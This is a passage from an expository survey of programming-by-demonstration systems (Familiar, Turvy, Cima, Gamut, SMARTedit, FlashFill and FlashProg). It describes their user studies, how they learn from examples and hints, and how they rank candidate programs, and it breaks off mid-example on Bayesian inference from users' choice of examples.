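In August 1998 Paynter tested an early version of Familiar on ten students and recent graduates. The two long tasks were copying a printed calendar into a spreadsheet of 221 cells, and downloading 63 images, converting them to another format and uploading the results. After a tutorial, they did each task without multiple selection, the ordinary technique of selecting many items and applying one command to all of them. Everyone who attempted the tasks this way chose to use Familiar rather than work by hand, and automated repetitive steps with it.

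Participants were less enthusiastic about Familiar when multiple selection was also available. All eight people who repeated the calendar task, or explained how they would do it, chose multiple selection, and only three also used Familiar. For the image task, all nine used Familiar, but mainly because multiple selection could not save files in a new format. Apart from that step and the ones next to it, they used multiple selection for 19 subtasks and Familiar for one. If anything, the comparison was biased toward Familiar, since people had just used it for the same task.

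None of Familiar's ten users complained of losing control, as Cypher's subjects had. Paynter attributes this to the design of the experiment, in which the tasks were tedious enough to make help welcome and nobody had to use Familiar. Familiar's users had also done a tutorial and started the recording themselves, whereas Eager had appeared without being asked for, to people who had never heard of it.

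One user accepted a wrong prediction, and the resulting program uploaded the same file about sixty times instead of uploading each file once. He made the same mistake in the next version of the task and never found out. The error was visible in the list of predicted commands, but he was inexperienced and in a hurry, did not understand the AppleScript wording well, and trusted the system. The version he used had no explanations and no button for rejecting a prediction. Paynter later added both but had not tested whether they would help someone who doesn't suspect a problem.

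Two experienced users objected to how Familiar handled the end of a task. They preferred multiple selection and the spreadsheet's AutoFill command, which continues a series such as "Monday, Tuesday" across whatever cells the user drags over. AutoFill also has to guess the pattern and doesn't show the values before filling them in, but the user can see exactly where it will stop.

Paynter also collected 17 repetitive tasks from users, existing software and the research literature, and worked out which of them Familiar could automate. Only five were practical with the programs then available. Familiar could have automated another two if applications had been able to record more of what users did. Seven more would have required additions to Familiar, such as working through files in a different order or finding patterns within text. The remaining three involved nested loops or different steps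 on each pass, which Familiar's method could not represent.

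## Turvy, Cima and Gamut: spoken and pointed hints

Eager and Familiar had to infer the pattern from the user's actions alone, although users often know which feature matters and could say so. Several people in the Metamouse study had wanted to do this. Maulsby therefore designed Turvy, a learner that would watch a demonstration and also accept spoken or pointed hints. A hint such as "it's before the colon" adds evidence about which features of the demonstration the user had in mind.

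Turvy was a design that never became a working program. Maulsby tested it in 1990 with the "Wizard of Oz" method. Users edited a bibliography in Microsoft Word while a hidden researcher played Turvy, using a second keyboard and mouse connected to the same Macintosh. They knew Turvy was a person, but the researcher spoke in clipped sentences, and users soon began to call Turvy "it".

The researcher had to stay within fixed limits. Turvy could recognize words, punctuation, capital letters and formats such as italics, but had no knowledge of authors, titles or dates. It was supposed to pick out only keywords from speech, such as "find", "before" and "colon" in a request to find surnames that come before a colon. Maulsby analyzed every task in advance and scripted Turvy's responses to the examples, which came in a fixed order. The researcher had to improvise only when a user made a mistake, gave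 an unexpected hint or taught in an unusual way.

### Finding the surname

In one of the hardest tasks, the user puts a heading such as "[Agre 88]" above each entry, made up of the first author's surname and the last two digits of the year. Maulsby gives the transcript of a user he calls Kate. The table shows the four entries that shaped Turvy's rule for surnames.

| Start of entry | Turvy's choice | Kate's hint | What settled the matter |
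|---|---|---|---|
| Philip E. Agre: | None; Kate demonstrates | It will sometimes be before a colon | The example and the hint |
| D. Angluin, C. H. Smith: | "Smith" | It's before the comma | A new example and the hint |
| Michalski R. S., J. G. Carbonell | "S." | The very first word | A guess that Turvy proposed |
| Kurt van Lehn: | "Lehn" | The last two words | A guess that Turvy proposed |

Given only the first example, Turvy would look for the simplest pattern that leads a search to "Agre". The pattern "a word" is too simple, because "Philip" and "E." come first. Turvy would therefore add the colon and italic title that follow the name. But it announced the pattern to Kate as "word before first colon", without the italics, apparently because she had mentioned only the colon.

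This pattern fails when an entry has two authors, since the colon comes after the second. Kate said she wanted the last name of the first author. Turvy could not interpret this, so it asked her to demonstrate. She selected the right name and mentioned the comma, and Turvy proposed "Word before first comma or colon?" The wider rule "before any punctuation" would also have fitted the two examples, but Turvy rejected it because Kate had said "comma" and had never selected an initial such as "E.", which comes before a period.

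Kate's next two hints fit the current entry but not an earlier one. "The very first word" describes "Michalski", but it would have picked "Philip" in the first entry. Turvy instead asked whether she had skipped back over words ending in a period, and she agreed. "The last two words" describes "van Lehn", but it would have turned "Agre" into "E. Agre". When Turvy asked what was different about this case, Kate could only say "Hmm". When it asked why she had selected those two words, she said they were his last name. Turvy then highlighted "van" and asked if it should look for that exact word. She hesitated and said that in this case it should.

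Her answer led to a rule that was too narrow, since requiring "van" would miss "de Raedt". The researcher could have proposed any lowercase word, which was the rule in Maulsby's own analysis of the task, but pretended not to know it to collect more data on how people explain things. In a later version of the dialogue, Turvy does propose "Lowercase word?", and the user, now called Pam, also hesitates and agrees. Lieberman and Maulsby (1996) explain that Pam is a composite of two users. In both versions, the user accepted Turvy's guess, although the two guesses lead to different rules.

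The year caused a different error. Kate said she was adding the last two digits of the date, but she typed "88" instead of copying it from the entry. Turvy took "last two digits" to mean the ones she had typed, found no source for them in her recent actions, and treated them as a constant. It discovered the mistake on the next entry, when it offered to type "88" again and Kate replied that she wanted the last two digits at the end. Turvy never accepted a spoken instruction without a demonstration, so it still asked her to show what she meant, and then proposed "Two digits before period at end of paragraph?"

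### Widening, narrowing or adding a case

If a search skips something the user wants, Turvy widens its search pattern by dropping either a property, such as italics, or the outermost punctuation. If a search selects something the user wants to skip, Turvy narrows the pattern by adding properties or more of the neighboring text. The revised pattern must still fit the earlier examples. If Turvy can't find one that does, it creates a separate pattern for the new case. It asks the user to confirm each of these changes.

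Sometimes the user corrects the action instead of the choice of object. In another of Maulsby's tasks, users replaced the colons between items with periods, but deleted any colon that was already next to a period. When Turvy predicts a replacement and the user makes a deletion instead, Turvy looks for an existing rule with the same steps as the user's. If it finds one, it adjusts the two rules' patterns so that the right rule applies. Otherwise it adds a new rule and narrows the old one. Turvy doesn't check whether the new rule conflicts with others until a conflict causes an error.

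Metamouse could not make these revisions, since a second example could not change how it had analyzed the first. But when Turvy widens a pattern, it keeps anything the user has suggested or confirmed unless the user says to drop it. This prevents a later coincidence from overriding a good hint, but it also preserves a bad answer. After Kate's "yes" to "van", for example, Turvy could not have widened the rule on its own to cover "de Raedt", and would have needed another special case.

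### Twelve people teach Turvy

Maulsby first planned to use menus and a keyboard, but the first person to try them misunderstood the menu commands. He switched to speech and let users choose their own words. Four people took part in a pilot study and eight in the main one: three secretaries, four computer scientists and a psychology student. *Teaching Agents to Learn* (Maulsby and Witten, 1997) instead reports seven main subjects. One pilot user refused to work with Turvy because he believed he would have to foresee every special case, as in writing a program.

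The others found that they could teach special cases as they came up. The task with the headings had 18 entries, and doing it by hand took more than 110 mouse clicks, 70 key presses and 90 menu commands. Lieberman and Maulsby report that Turvy did nearly all the editing on 14 entries, while the other four served as examples. Turvy made an average of four mistakes, which users had to correct.

Users learned to describe text in Turvy's terms, but only after hearing Turvy do so. In the first pilot sessions, Turvy did not describe its actions, and users did not know how to answer its questions. In the main study, it described each pattern the first time it searched for it, and people began to say "the word before a colon" where they had said "the author's name". Talkative users went back to their own terms when a difficult case first arose, but used more of Turvy's the second time. Maulsby counted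 these phrases to check his impressions, and warned that the group was too small and varied for statistical conclusions. The same gap between the user's concepts and the system's exists in later phone assistants, which accept typed explanations.

Pointing was a failure in Turvy. Maulsby had expected users to point at nearby text that would help Turvy find the right place, but almost nobody did, perhaps because people normally point at something on a screen only to select it. When Turvy pointed at the colon after a surname and asked if it was important, pilot users thought it was about to copy the colon by mistake. Users also hesitated when Turvy asked them to point at a distinguishing property of the text, such as its format, because there was no separate piece of text to point at.

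Open questions such as "What's different about this case?" also confused people. Maulsby reports that when Turvy proposed a guess instead, users almost always replied with the correct feature, even if Turvy hadn't mentioned it and there was no menu to choose from. Presumably the guess showed them what kind of answer Turvy could use. Someone who hears "Should I look for a word before a comma?" learns that punctuation is a possible answer, and can reply that the colon matters instead.

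This is stronger evidence than a series of "yes" answers would be. Peridot's users tended to accept whatever the system proposed, and Kate's answer about "van" looks similar. But a user who supplies a different feature must have understood the question. Turvy may have differed from Peridot because it usually guessed just after the user had corrected a mistake, when the user already knew that something was wrong and what the right choice was.

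Maulsby noticed two styles of teaching. Five of the eight main subjects were talkative. They described the task before starting, did one example and asked Turvy to try the next. The other three, all programmers, worked silently until Turvy noticed a repetition and offered to take over. They were more likely to tell Turvy to skip a difficult case than to explain it. A system that depends on explanations would therefore get fewer from some users, who would tend to leave out the exceptions.

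### What the researcher may have added

All the main subjects said they would use Turvy if it were real. Most also said they trusted it more to understand speech because they knew a person was playing it. Maulsby called this kind of problem the key risk of the method, though he worried more about the researcher than the users. A person playing a limited machine may apply more intelligence than they realize, and so get results that no program could match. Maulsby had tried to prevent this with scripts and a detailed analysis of each task.

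The transcripts suggest where some of that intelligence could have come in. After the first example, Kate asked, "Do you want another demo?" Turvy correctly took this to mean the example was finished, and offered to try the next entry. A person does this easily, but a program that spots keywords would need a rule for it. The researcher also noticed when a question upset or puzzled a user, and reworded it.

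The published descriptions disagree about what Turvy did with speech. In his original account, Maulsby specifies that Turvy matches keywords with the examples and does not parse sentences. But in their 1997 article, Maulsby and Witten attribute some of the errors of Turvy's successor to its keyword spotting, and contrast it with Turvy, which "parses sentences". If the later description is right, the researcher went beyond the design.

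### Cima: hints as one kind of evidence

That successor, Cima (pronounced "Chee-mah"), was a real program, though it implemented only the part of Turvy that learns data descriptions. Users typed their verbal hints. To point at something, they selected it and chose "Look at this" from a menu.

Maulsby and Witten show in *Learning to Describe Data in Actions* how hints change what Cima learns. A user wants it to find local phone numbers, which have the area code 617, in a list of addresses. The first line of the list contains three of them, (617) 243-6166, (617) 220-7299 and (617) 284-4707. The next line contains (403) 255-6191, which isn't local. The user selects each number without its area code.

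| How the user teaches | Rule after the first example | Does Cima wrongly select 255-6191? | Rule after that number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | Exactly "243-6166" | Yes | Three digits, a dash and four digits, after "617) " |
| Pointing at "(617)" | Exactly "243-6166", after "(617) " | No | Three digits, a dash and four digits, after "(617) " |
| Saying "it follows my area code" and "any numbers OK" | Any two numbers joined by a dash, after ") " | Yes | Any two numbers joined by a dash, after "617) " |

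Given only examples, Cima first examines just the selected text. After the second number it generalizes to three digits, a dash and four digits, which also matches 255-6191. The user rejects that prediction, but no pattern within the selected text separates the local numbers from 255-6191, so Cima can only list the three local numbers as special cases. It treats the need for a list as a sign that it is looking at the wrong features, so it examines the text around each number and finds the area code.

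If the user points at "(617)", Cima examines that text from the start, and the user never has to correct a wrong prediction. The spoken hint is less precise because Cima recognizes the word "follows" but not "area code". It looks for something significant just before the number and picks the closing parenthesis, because punctuation tends to be significant in text. It learns that the digits 617 matter only after the user rejects a prediction. Pointing is the more useful hint in this example, but Turvy's users had hardly ever done it.

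Cima builds a rule by adding one feature at a time. It stops when the rule excludes all the negative examples and contains enough information to act on, such as where a piece of text begins and ends. To choose the next feature, Cima runs the candidates through a series of tests and keeps only the highest-scoring ones after each test.

The first test is whether anyone has suggested the feature. A feature scores 1 if the user says outright that it is relevant, about 0.75 if Cima infers this from pointing, 0 if nobody has mentioned it, and -1 if the user says it is irrelevant. A vague hint can have several interpretations, so several features may tie.

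The second test is how well a feature fits the examples. Cima takes the proportion of the matching examples that are positive and multiplies it by the proportion of the positive examples that match. Maulsby and Witten compare three features in a case with four positive examples:

- Feature A matches two positive examples and no negative ones, so it scores 1 × 1/2 = 1/2.
- Feature B matches all four positive examples but also four negative ones, so it scores 1/2 × 1 = 1/2.
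- Feature C matches three positive examples and one negative one, so it scores 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16.

Cima would choose C and then add another feature to exclude the remaining negative example. If features are still tied after this test, Cima considers how useful each is for the action, whether it appears in other rules, and how noticeable that kind of feature usually is.

Cima uses the examples to choose between interpretations of a hint, but it considers the hint first, so the examples can't overrule a hint that is wrong. Maulsby and Witten gave the user's suggestions priority "as a matter of courtesy". Cima can at most warn the user that a suggestion makes the description inconsistent or too complicated.

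Cima can also learn a false rule without any misleading hint. The last line of the list contains (617) 937-1064, then a semicolon, then 339-8184 with no area code. The user wants this number too, so Cima adds a second rule that accepts a number after a semicolon. The rule fits the list, but if someone in another city had two numbers and the list gave the area code only for the first, Cima would treat the second as local. The examples include no such case, so a user who saw only the correct selection would have no reason to give a hint about semicolons.

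### Testing Cima on Turvy's users

Cima was not ready for live users, so Maulsby and Witten tested it on records of what people had shown and told Turvy. They converted spoken hints into text and pointing into selections. Because Cima could not learn sequences of actions, they taught it each kind of data, such as surnames or dates, separately. It reached 95% of Turvy's accuracy in predicting what users wanted to select.

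This shows that a program given the same information could do most of what the researcher had done, but not that Cima could have obtained that information. Many of the hints came from questions that the researcher had chosen, and had reworded when users were puzzled. Maulsby and Witten had also used the Turvy data to design and tune Cima, so the test was not independent.

Cima's rules were clumsier in places. Turvy could put "colon or comma" inside one pattern, but Cima needed a separate rule for each. In this comparison, both treated the literal word "Michalski" as a special case, so neither would have recognized the next author whose initials came after the surname. Kate's session had produced a better rule, which skipped back over initials, because she had confirmed Turvy's guess.

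Maulsby and Witten also compared Cima's performance with and without the hints, and found that on average the hints did not significantly improve learning. Some users had given hints that did not refer to any particular example. Cima applied these too broadly and had to include the suggested features even where they did not belong, which made its rules too specific. The researcher playing Turvy had apparently interpreted the same hints more narrowly without realizing it. Maulsby had described this risk, and it affected the use of hints, the feature that set Turvy apart from earlier systems.

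They responded by changing Cima to prefer the features in such hints without being required to use them. They also recommended an interface that ties every hint to an example. In their 1997 article, they conclude that even ambiguous hints improve learning if a system has other knowledge to interpret them with. The phone numbers illustrate how this can happen, but the comparison on real users' hints does not support it as a general claim.

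### Gamut: making hidden information visible

Turvy's users could usually find the relevant feature in the text, even if they had trouble naming it. In other tasks, the relevant feature isn't on the screen. Richard McDaniel encountered this problem with Gamut, a system he developed with Myers for building video games and similar software without writing code. McDaniel's *Demonstrating the Hidden Features That Make an Application Work* gives the example of a bishop in chess, whose appearance doesn't show that it can move only diagonally.

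McDaniel argues that systems like Eager, which watch people work, avoid this problem by learning only simple behaviors. If they find no pattern, the user can carry on by hand. Someone building a game expects the system to learn whatever behavior they demonstrate, so Gamut has the user draw the missing information.

In one Gamut example, the user wants a spaceship to keep flying in a certain direction. The picture of the ship doesn't show its speed or direction, so the user attaches an arrow to it. The arrow is a guide object, visible while the user builds the game but not when someone plays it. To demonstrate one step of the flight, the user moves the ship and the arrow together to the point where the arrow ended, then highlights the arrow's original position. Gamut provides "temporal ghosts" for referring to the recent past in this way.

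Suppose the arrow is 30 pixels long and points to the right. The demonstration fits both "move 30 pixels to the right" and "move to the end of the arrow", but the two rules give different results once the ship turns. Highlighting the arrow leads Gamut to look for a relationship between it and the ship's movement. McDaniel calls this highlight a focus hint. When the possible rules are complicated, he prefers focus hints to a list of those rules, since users can choose reliably between a few short phrases but not between expressions nested several levels deep in a program. Cima also accepted focus hints, including negative ones that marked an object as irrelevant.

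Users can store other information in the margins around the game, where players won't see it. In tic-tac-toe, for example, a marker in the margin can record whose turn it is. The user might first demonstrate that clicking a square places a blue piece, and later that it places a red one. The clicks look the same, so a system that used only the board might find no reason for the difference or pick a coincidence, such as which square the user clicked. If the user highlights the marker, Gamut can make the color depend on it.

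Gamut learns such conditions by comparing each new example with the behavior it has already learned. If the new example leaves out some of the earlier steps, Gamut puts those steps inside an "if" and uses a decision tree, a branching series of tests learned from examples, to determine when they apply. Users press "Do Something" to show what should happen and "Stop That" to reject what the game has just done, which gives Gamut a negative example. When Gamut cannot find an explanation, it prompts the user to highlight something relevant.

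That request resembles the ones that confused Turvy's users, but it is easier to answer because Gamut's users have set out to build something, and the relevant object is often one they drew for this purpose. Turvy's users had to find a feature in text that somebody else had written, and sometimes there was nothing separate to point at. But a Gamut user has to think of drawing the arrow in the first place. Most Metamouse users never thought of using a moving construction line, and a guide object can require the same kind of insight. McDaniel accepts this burden, arguing that the user is still doing the difficult part of programming, and that if the user doesn't know how a behavior works, the system won't be able to work it out either.

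McDaniel and Myers tested Gamut's techniques in a formal study with nonprogrammers. Users of Gamut said they would have liked to see the program it had inferred. Gamut didn't display the program, so they had to play the game to find errors and then correct them with further examples. A user can highlight the arrow to show that it matters, but can't see how Gamut has used it. If Gamut used only the arrow's horizontal length, every test in which the ship flew level would look right.

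## SMARTedit and FlashFill: keeping every procedure that fits and ranking them

Most of the systems described so far, such as Eager, settle on one generalization and look for another when an example contradicts it. SMARTedit, a text editor from the University of Washington, keeps every procedure that fits the examples and drops one only when a new example contradicts it. It can therefore be wrong about the next step and still have the right procedure among its candidates.

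Machine-learning researchers call the set of surviving candidates a version space. Lau, Wolfman and colleagues (2003) define it formally in *Programming by Demonstration Using Version Space Algebra*. Let H be all the procedures that the system can express, and let D be the examples so far, each of which pairs an input i with an output o. Then:

VS = {h ∈ H : h(i) = o for every (i, o) in D}

SMARTedit treats the state of the editor before an action (the text, cursor position, clipboard and selection) as the input and the state afterwards as the output. If a user moves the cursor from the start of row 5 to the start of row 6, the version space contains both "move to the next row" and "move to row 6", but not "move to row 7".

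Because SMARTedit compares states rather than keystrokes, it doesn't matter if the user overshoots and comes back, or makes a typing error and corrects it. The order of the actions still matters, because SMARTedit learns each step separately.

### Storing the candidates

A system can't list every candidate procedure because there are too many. Lau and colleagues instead build large version spaces from small ones using three operations, which they call version space algebra.

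A union combines alternatives. An action in SMARTedit may be a cursor movement, an insertion, a deletion or one of several clipboard commands, so the version space for actions is the union of the version spaces for these types. As soon as the user moves the cursor, the version spaces for all the other types become empty.

A join combines parts that a procedure needs together, such as a row and a column, or the first action and the second. If the parts are independent, so that any surviving rule for the row can go with any surviving rule for the column, SMARTedit stores the two sets separately and works out the combinations only when it needs them. For a procedure with five steps and six possible descriptions at each, it would store 30 descriptions instead of 7,776 procedures. If the parts depend on each other, as a paste depends on an earlier cut or copy, the designer must either have the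 system check the combinations, which takes more time and space, or let some impossible programs into the version space.

A transformation adapts a general rule to a particular use. The rule "add 1" becomes "move to the next row" when SMARTedit applies it to row numbers, and the same rule can supply the next number in a numbered list. Designers can therefore reuse simple version spaces in other applications.

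Sets of search strings can be stored even more compactly. If the user stops just before the text "<!-- draft", they may have been looking for "<", "<!", "<!-" or any longer prefix of that text. SMARTedit stores only the shortest and longest possibilities, since everything in between also fits.

### Deleting comments from a web page

*Learning Repetitive Text-editing Procedures with SMARTedit*, an earlier book chapter by Lau, Wolfman and colleagues, works through an example in which a user wants to delete all the comments from an HTML file. Each comment begins with "<!--" and ends with "-->". The user presses a record button, moves the cursor from the start of a line to the first comment, which comes right after the word "sample", deletes the comment and stops recording. The second comment comes after the word "comments". The table shows what happens to the candidates for the cursor movement.

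| Candidate | Fits the first comment? | Fits the second comment? |
|---|---|---|
| Move to column 19 | Yes | No |
| Move forward 19 characters | Yes | No |
| Move to just after "sample", "ample" or a shorter ending, down to "le" | Yes | No |
| Move to just after "e" | No, because the cursor passed the "e" in "some" | No |
| Move to just before "<", "<!", "<!-" or "<!--" | Yes | Yes |
| Move to just before a longer string that includes the first comment's own words | Yes | No |

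After the first demonstration, the user can ask SMARTedit to try the next step. It runs every remaining candidate on the current text and groups the candidates by result. The probability of a result is the total weight of the candidates that produce it:

P(result) = sum of P(h) over all h that produce that result

Under this rule, the system may not choose the position given by the most likely candidate. Suppose the cursor is on row 4 and three candidates remain: "before the next '<'" with a weight of 45%, "the start of the next row" with 30%, and "the start of row 5" with 25%. If the next "<" is not at the start of row 5, the system still chooses the start of row 5, because the last two candidates both give that position and their weights add up to 55%.

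In the chapter's example, SMARTedit's most likely guess, with a probability of 40%, is to move to the second comment, which is correct. If it had been wrong, the user could have pressed "Try another guess" to see the next most likely result. Once the user accepts the move, SMARTedit treats it as a second example and removes the candidates that don't fit it.

It then predicts the move to the third comment with a probability of 100%, although four candidates remain, because all four lead to the same place in this text. If a bold tag, "<b>", had come before the third comment, the candidate "<" would have stopped there while the other three went on to the comment. The user would then have had another chance to correct the procedure, if they were still checking each step and had not already pressed "Run program".

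The designers set the weights by judgment, making searches for text more likely than fixed rows and columns, and strings of five characters more likely than shorter or longer ones. In the 2003 version of the same task, the extra weight on five-character strings led to a wrong first guess. SMARTedit gave a probability of 36% to stopping after the word "example" in the second paragraph, because "ample" has five characters and "<!--" has only four. The right move came second, with 26%. One press of a button corrected the mistake, and the probability of the right move rose to 93% for the next comment.

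The same approach can handle uncertainty about where a loop begins and ends. Normally, users press a button before and after each repetition. Lau and colleagues also tried a version in which users pressed it only once, at the start, and SMARTedit kept candidates for every possible loop length. In a third version, SMARTedit monitored the user's actions continuously, as Eager does, and kept candidates for every possible starting point as well. Its storage then grew with the cube of the number of actions, and they found this version less useful because any new action might be the start of another program.

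### How many demonstrations it took

Lau and colleagues tested SMARTedit on 30 repetitive editing tasks. For each task, they counted how many demonstrations SMARTedit needed before it could do all the remaining repetitions correctly.

| Demonstrations needed | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 9 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 to 6 | 5 |
| 10 | 2 |
| 19 | 1 |

The larger test gave a more mixed result than the earlier chapter, which had reported that every task took between one and three demonstrations. One of the tasks that needed six demonstrations had only seven repetitions to do. One of the researchers, who knew how to teach the system, gave the demonstrations. One of the nine easiest tasks contained an inner loop that SMARTedit could repeat but could not end without the user's help.

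Six computer science students then had a five-minute introduction and tried seven tasks, first with SMARTedit and afterwards by hand. All six finished tasks 1 to 4 and task 6, and four finished task 5. Only one managed the inner loop in task 7 as intended, while another avoided it by going through the text twice. Most of the others assumed that SMARTedit would learn when to leave the loop. SMARTedit began to save time after about 15 repetitions for these beginners and after five for two of its designers.

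The students' main complaint was that they could not undo more than one step. If a user accepts a wrong prediction, SMARTedit removes every candidate that disagrees with it, including the right one. Later examples may then eliminate the rest, leaving the version space empty, and the user has to start again. Lau and colleagues note that a system could keep the candidates that don't fit and give them a small weight, but this would make it harder to rule out anything from one or two examples.

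### FlashFill: only the input and the result

FlashFill applies a similar method to spreadsheets, but its users don't have to demonstrate any steps. They type the result they want next to one or more inputs, and FlashFill fills in the rest of the column. Gulwani (2011) found that people on Excel help forums usually explained what they wanted with pairs of inputs and outputs. *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples*, the paper that reports this, also describes the FlashFill prototype. Microsoft released FlashFill as part of Excel 2013.

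In one exchange, a user wanted to extract phone numbers such as 865-000-0000 from longer entries. An expert first suggested taking the 12 characters after the first "]", which failed on a row without a bracket. The second suggestion took the text around the first hyphen, and failed on a row containing the name "GEDA-MARY". The third, which worked, looked for three characters, a hyphen, three characters, a hyphen and four characters. Such exchanges could take days, and Gulwani wanted a program to do the expert's job in seconds.

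He reserves the term "programming by example" for systems like FlashFill, which are given only the input and the finished output. SMARTedit is also given the state after each action, so its users have to divide the task into segments and perform the steps in a consistent order. FlashFill's users don't have to do this, but FlashFill has to work out the steps as well as the rules behind them.

To make this possible, Gulwani restricts the programs that FlashFill can write. A program joins pieces of text end to end, and each piece is either fixed text or part of the input. FlashFill describes a part of the input by where it starts and ends, for example "from the first digit to the end". It builds the patterns for these positions from a limited list of tokens, such as a run of digits, a run of capital letters, or a hyphen. A piece can repeat in a loop, and the program can choose between several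 formulas with an "if" at the top.

Suppose the input is "(425)-706-7709" and the user types "425-706-7709". FlashFill could copy "425" and then everything after the closing parenthesis. It could also copy the three numbers separately and insert hyphens between them. Only the second program works on "510.220.5586", which has no hyphens to copy.

FlashFill stores all such programs in a graph. It creates a node for each position in the output, including the beginning and the end, and draws an edge from each node to every later one. Each edge stands for the text between its two nodes, and its label lists every way to produce that text. Any path from the first node to the last is a complete program. For the 12 characters of "425-706-7709", the graph has 13 nodes and 78 edges, but it covers 2^11 = 2,048 ways of dividing the output into pieces. Each division represents many programs, because there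 may be many ways to produce each piece. For example, 706 is both the second number in the input and the text between the input's two hyphens.

When the user gives a second example, FlashFill builds another graph and keeps only the programs that appear in both. If there are none, it divides the examples into groups, finds a program for each group, and looks for a condition that distinguishes the groups. It can learn, for example, to add the area code 425 only to phone numbers that lack one.

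### Ranking and its mistakes

Among the remaining programs, FlashFill ranks those with fewer pieces higher. It also ranks copied text above fixed text, broad character classes above narrow ones, and positions that depend on a pattern above those that count characters from one end. Gulwani admits that some of these preferences are subjective, though he found that they worked well.

Any such ranking can pick the wrong procedure because of a coincidence in an example. Pu, Ellis and colleagues (2020) describe one such failure in *Program Synthesis with Pragmatic Communication*. A system like FlashFill received the input "Richard Feynman" with the output "Mr Feynman". Its ranking penalized fixed text, so it took the "r" in "Mr" from "Richard", and it then turned "Stephen Wolfram" into "Ms Wolfram".

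FlashFill partly guards against such errors by running all the stored programs on every row and highlighting any cell where their outputs differ. The user can right-click on the cell and choose another output or type a new one. In the Feynman example, a program that always writes "Mr" also fits, so FlashFill would highlight the cell next to "Stephen Wolfram".

The highlighting can't show where possible conditions disagree, because FlashFill stores many formulas for each group of examples but only one condition for choosing between the groups. One of Gulwani's colleagues had weekly visit statistics and wanted to add up the visits to pages in a "pictures" directory. He gave examples in which the output was the number of visits for those pages and 0 for all others. FlashFill had no token for the word "pictures", but it got every row right. Gulwani looked at the program and found that it counted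 slashes, which worked because every address in the pictures directory had six and no other address did.

Gulwani presents this as a success, and the program did work on that week's spreadsheet. But if somebody added a page at ".../pubs/2011/slides.html" a week later, the program would count its visits, because that address also has six slashes. It would also miss a picture page stored one level higher. The user could not have detected either problem from the results, which were all correct.

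Gulwani argues that a spreadsheet user needs only a program that gives the right results for the rows in the spreadsheet, not the one true program. This makes the problem easier for FlashFill than for systems whose procedures people save and run again. It also explains why he highlights existing rows instead of inventing new inputs to tell the candidate programs apart.

Gulwani tested the prototype on more than 100 problems from help forums and the Excel team. It took less than a tenth of a second on average and never needed more than four rounds of corrections. One round was usually enough if the user started with an example of each format in the column. Someone who fills in only the first two rows may miss some formats. The test did not measure how often real users noticed the highlighted cells.

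FlashFill can sometimes detect a mistake in the user's examples. One user typed "Kimberley, J." for Kimberly Jones. No formula fit both this example and the others, and FlashFill found no condition that distinguished it from them, so it set the example aside and asked whether the user had meant "Kimberly, J." This avoids the kind of collapse that SMARTedit's users complained about, but only when one example clearly stands out from the rest.

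### Reading programs or answering questions

After FlashFill's release, a writer of several Excel textbooks warned that it could produce "lots of bad data" because users might not notice the exceptions. Mayer, Soares and colleagues (2015) quote him in *User Interaction Models for Disambiguation in Programming by Example*, where they compare two ways of giving users more control. They built both into FlashProg, a tool for extracting tables from text files by highlighting examples.

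The first method lets users browse the candidate programs. FlashProg translates the highest-ranked program into English, and users can click on any part of it to see up to five alternatives. Hovering over an alternative shows what it would select in the text. FlashProg can offer these alternatives because its version space stores the options for each part separately.

The second method is to ask the user questions. FlashProg replaces parts of the highest-ranked program with alternatives, runs the resulting programs on the user's file, and finds the first place where their output differs from the original program's. The user might then have to choose whether to highlight "D. Richards", "C. D. Richards" or nothing. The answer becomes a new example, which always eliminates some candidates. But FlashProg considers only the ten best alternatives, so the right answer may not be among the choices,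 and the user then has to highlight it by hand.

Mayer and colleagues had 29 people, most with programming experience, extract data from three files: a list of banks, some Amazon search results, and a log from a biology experiment. Each person did one task with the basic tool, one with the program browser, and one with the questions. The researchers counted errors at places in each file that they had chosen in advance as easy to get wrong.

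| | Browsing programs | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer errors than with the basic tool? | Yes (p = 0.06) | Yes (p = 0.01) |
| People who used the feature when they had it | 13 of 29 | 27 of 29 |
| Average rating for usefulness, out of 7 | 4.2 | 5.4 |

Neither method significantly changed how long people took. The evidence for questions is stronger than the evidence for browsing, whose effect on errors was not quite significant at the usual 0.05 level. Most people did not use the program browser, although it opened automatically, and nine of the 13 who did use it did not report using the alternatives. Mayer and colleagues suspect that the browser reduced errors mainly because people spent longer looking at the screen. More than 50 other people dropped out of the study, so the results may be biased toward patient users.

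An example from Mayer and colleagues suggests why browsing was unpopular. To extract a list of authors, the correct program takes everything between the first space and "the first occurrence of Dot after CamelCase". This works because FlashProg counts "Wang" as CamelCase, a term programmers normally use for words with capitals in the middle. Even a programmer would not easily come up with this rule, as Mayer and colleagues concede, but a user can answer a question about "D. Richards" without understanding it.

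However, the questions cover only the user's current file. After answering them, people were somewhat more confident in their results, but not significantly more willing to trust the program on other files. This seems reasonable, because candidates that agree on every line of this month's log may still differ on next month's. Socrates, the photo-editing program, can ask about imagined pictures and so find differences between candidates that the user's own pictures don't reveal, though some of its questions may be about cases that never come up.

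Users may do better with a readable rule. *ValiAssist* describes a system for instructors who review AI-generated feedback on students' programs. When an instructor rewrites a comment, the system infers a rule of the form "when this occurs, make this change", which the instructor can inspect, edit and apply to other students. In a study, 16 instructors corrected faulty rules with 77% accuracy, compared with 32% when they used a version with ordinary prose. They edited a single rule about a subject they knew well, whereas FlashProg's users had to choose among descriptions of character patterns.

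### What the choice of example reveals

SMARTedit and FlashFill use an example only to test whether each candidate fits. But users often have several examples to choose from, and the choice can itself be evidence. Bayes' rule shows how to use it. If h is a procedure and d is a demonstration, then:

P(h | d) ∝ P(d | h) P(h)

P(h) is the probability of procedure h before the demonstration, and P(d | h) is the probability that a user who meant h would give demonstration d. SMARTedit in effect sets P(d | h) to 1 for every procedure that fits the demonstration and 0 for the others. The ranking of the procedures that fit then depends only on P(h), which the designers chose.

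Suppose a user wants to move some invoices to an archive. The folder contains PDF files and spreadsheets, and the system considers two procedures equally likely: "move the PDF invoices" and "move all the invoices". The user moves a PDF. This fits both procedures, while moving a spreadsheet would have fitted only the second. What the system should conclude depends on how the user came to choose a PDF:

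| How the user chose | P(d) if they meant only PDFs | P(d) if they meant all invoices | Probability of "only PDFs" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the first invoice in a list that starts with PDFs | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Picked at random between the kinds that fit | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Picked the kind that would help the system most | 1 | 1/3 | 3/4 |

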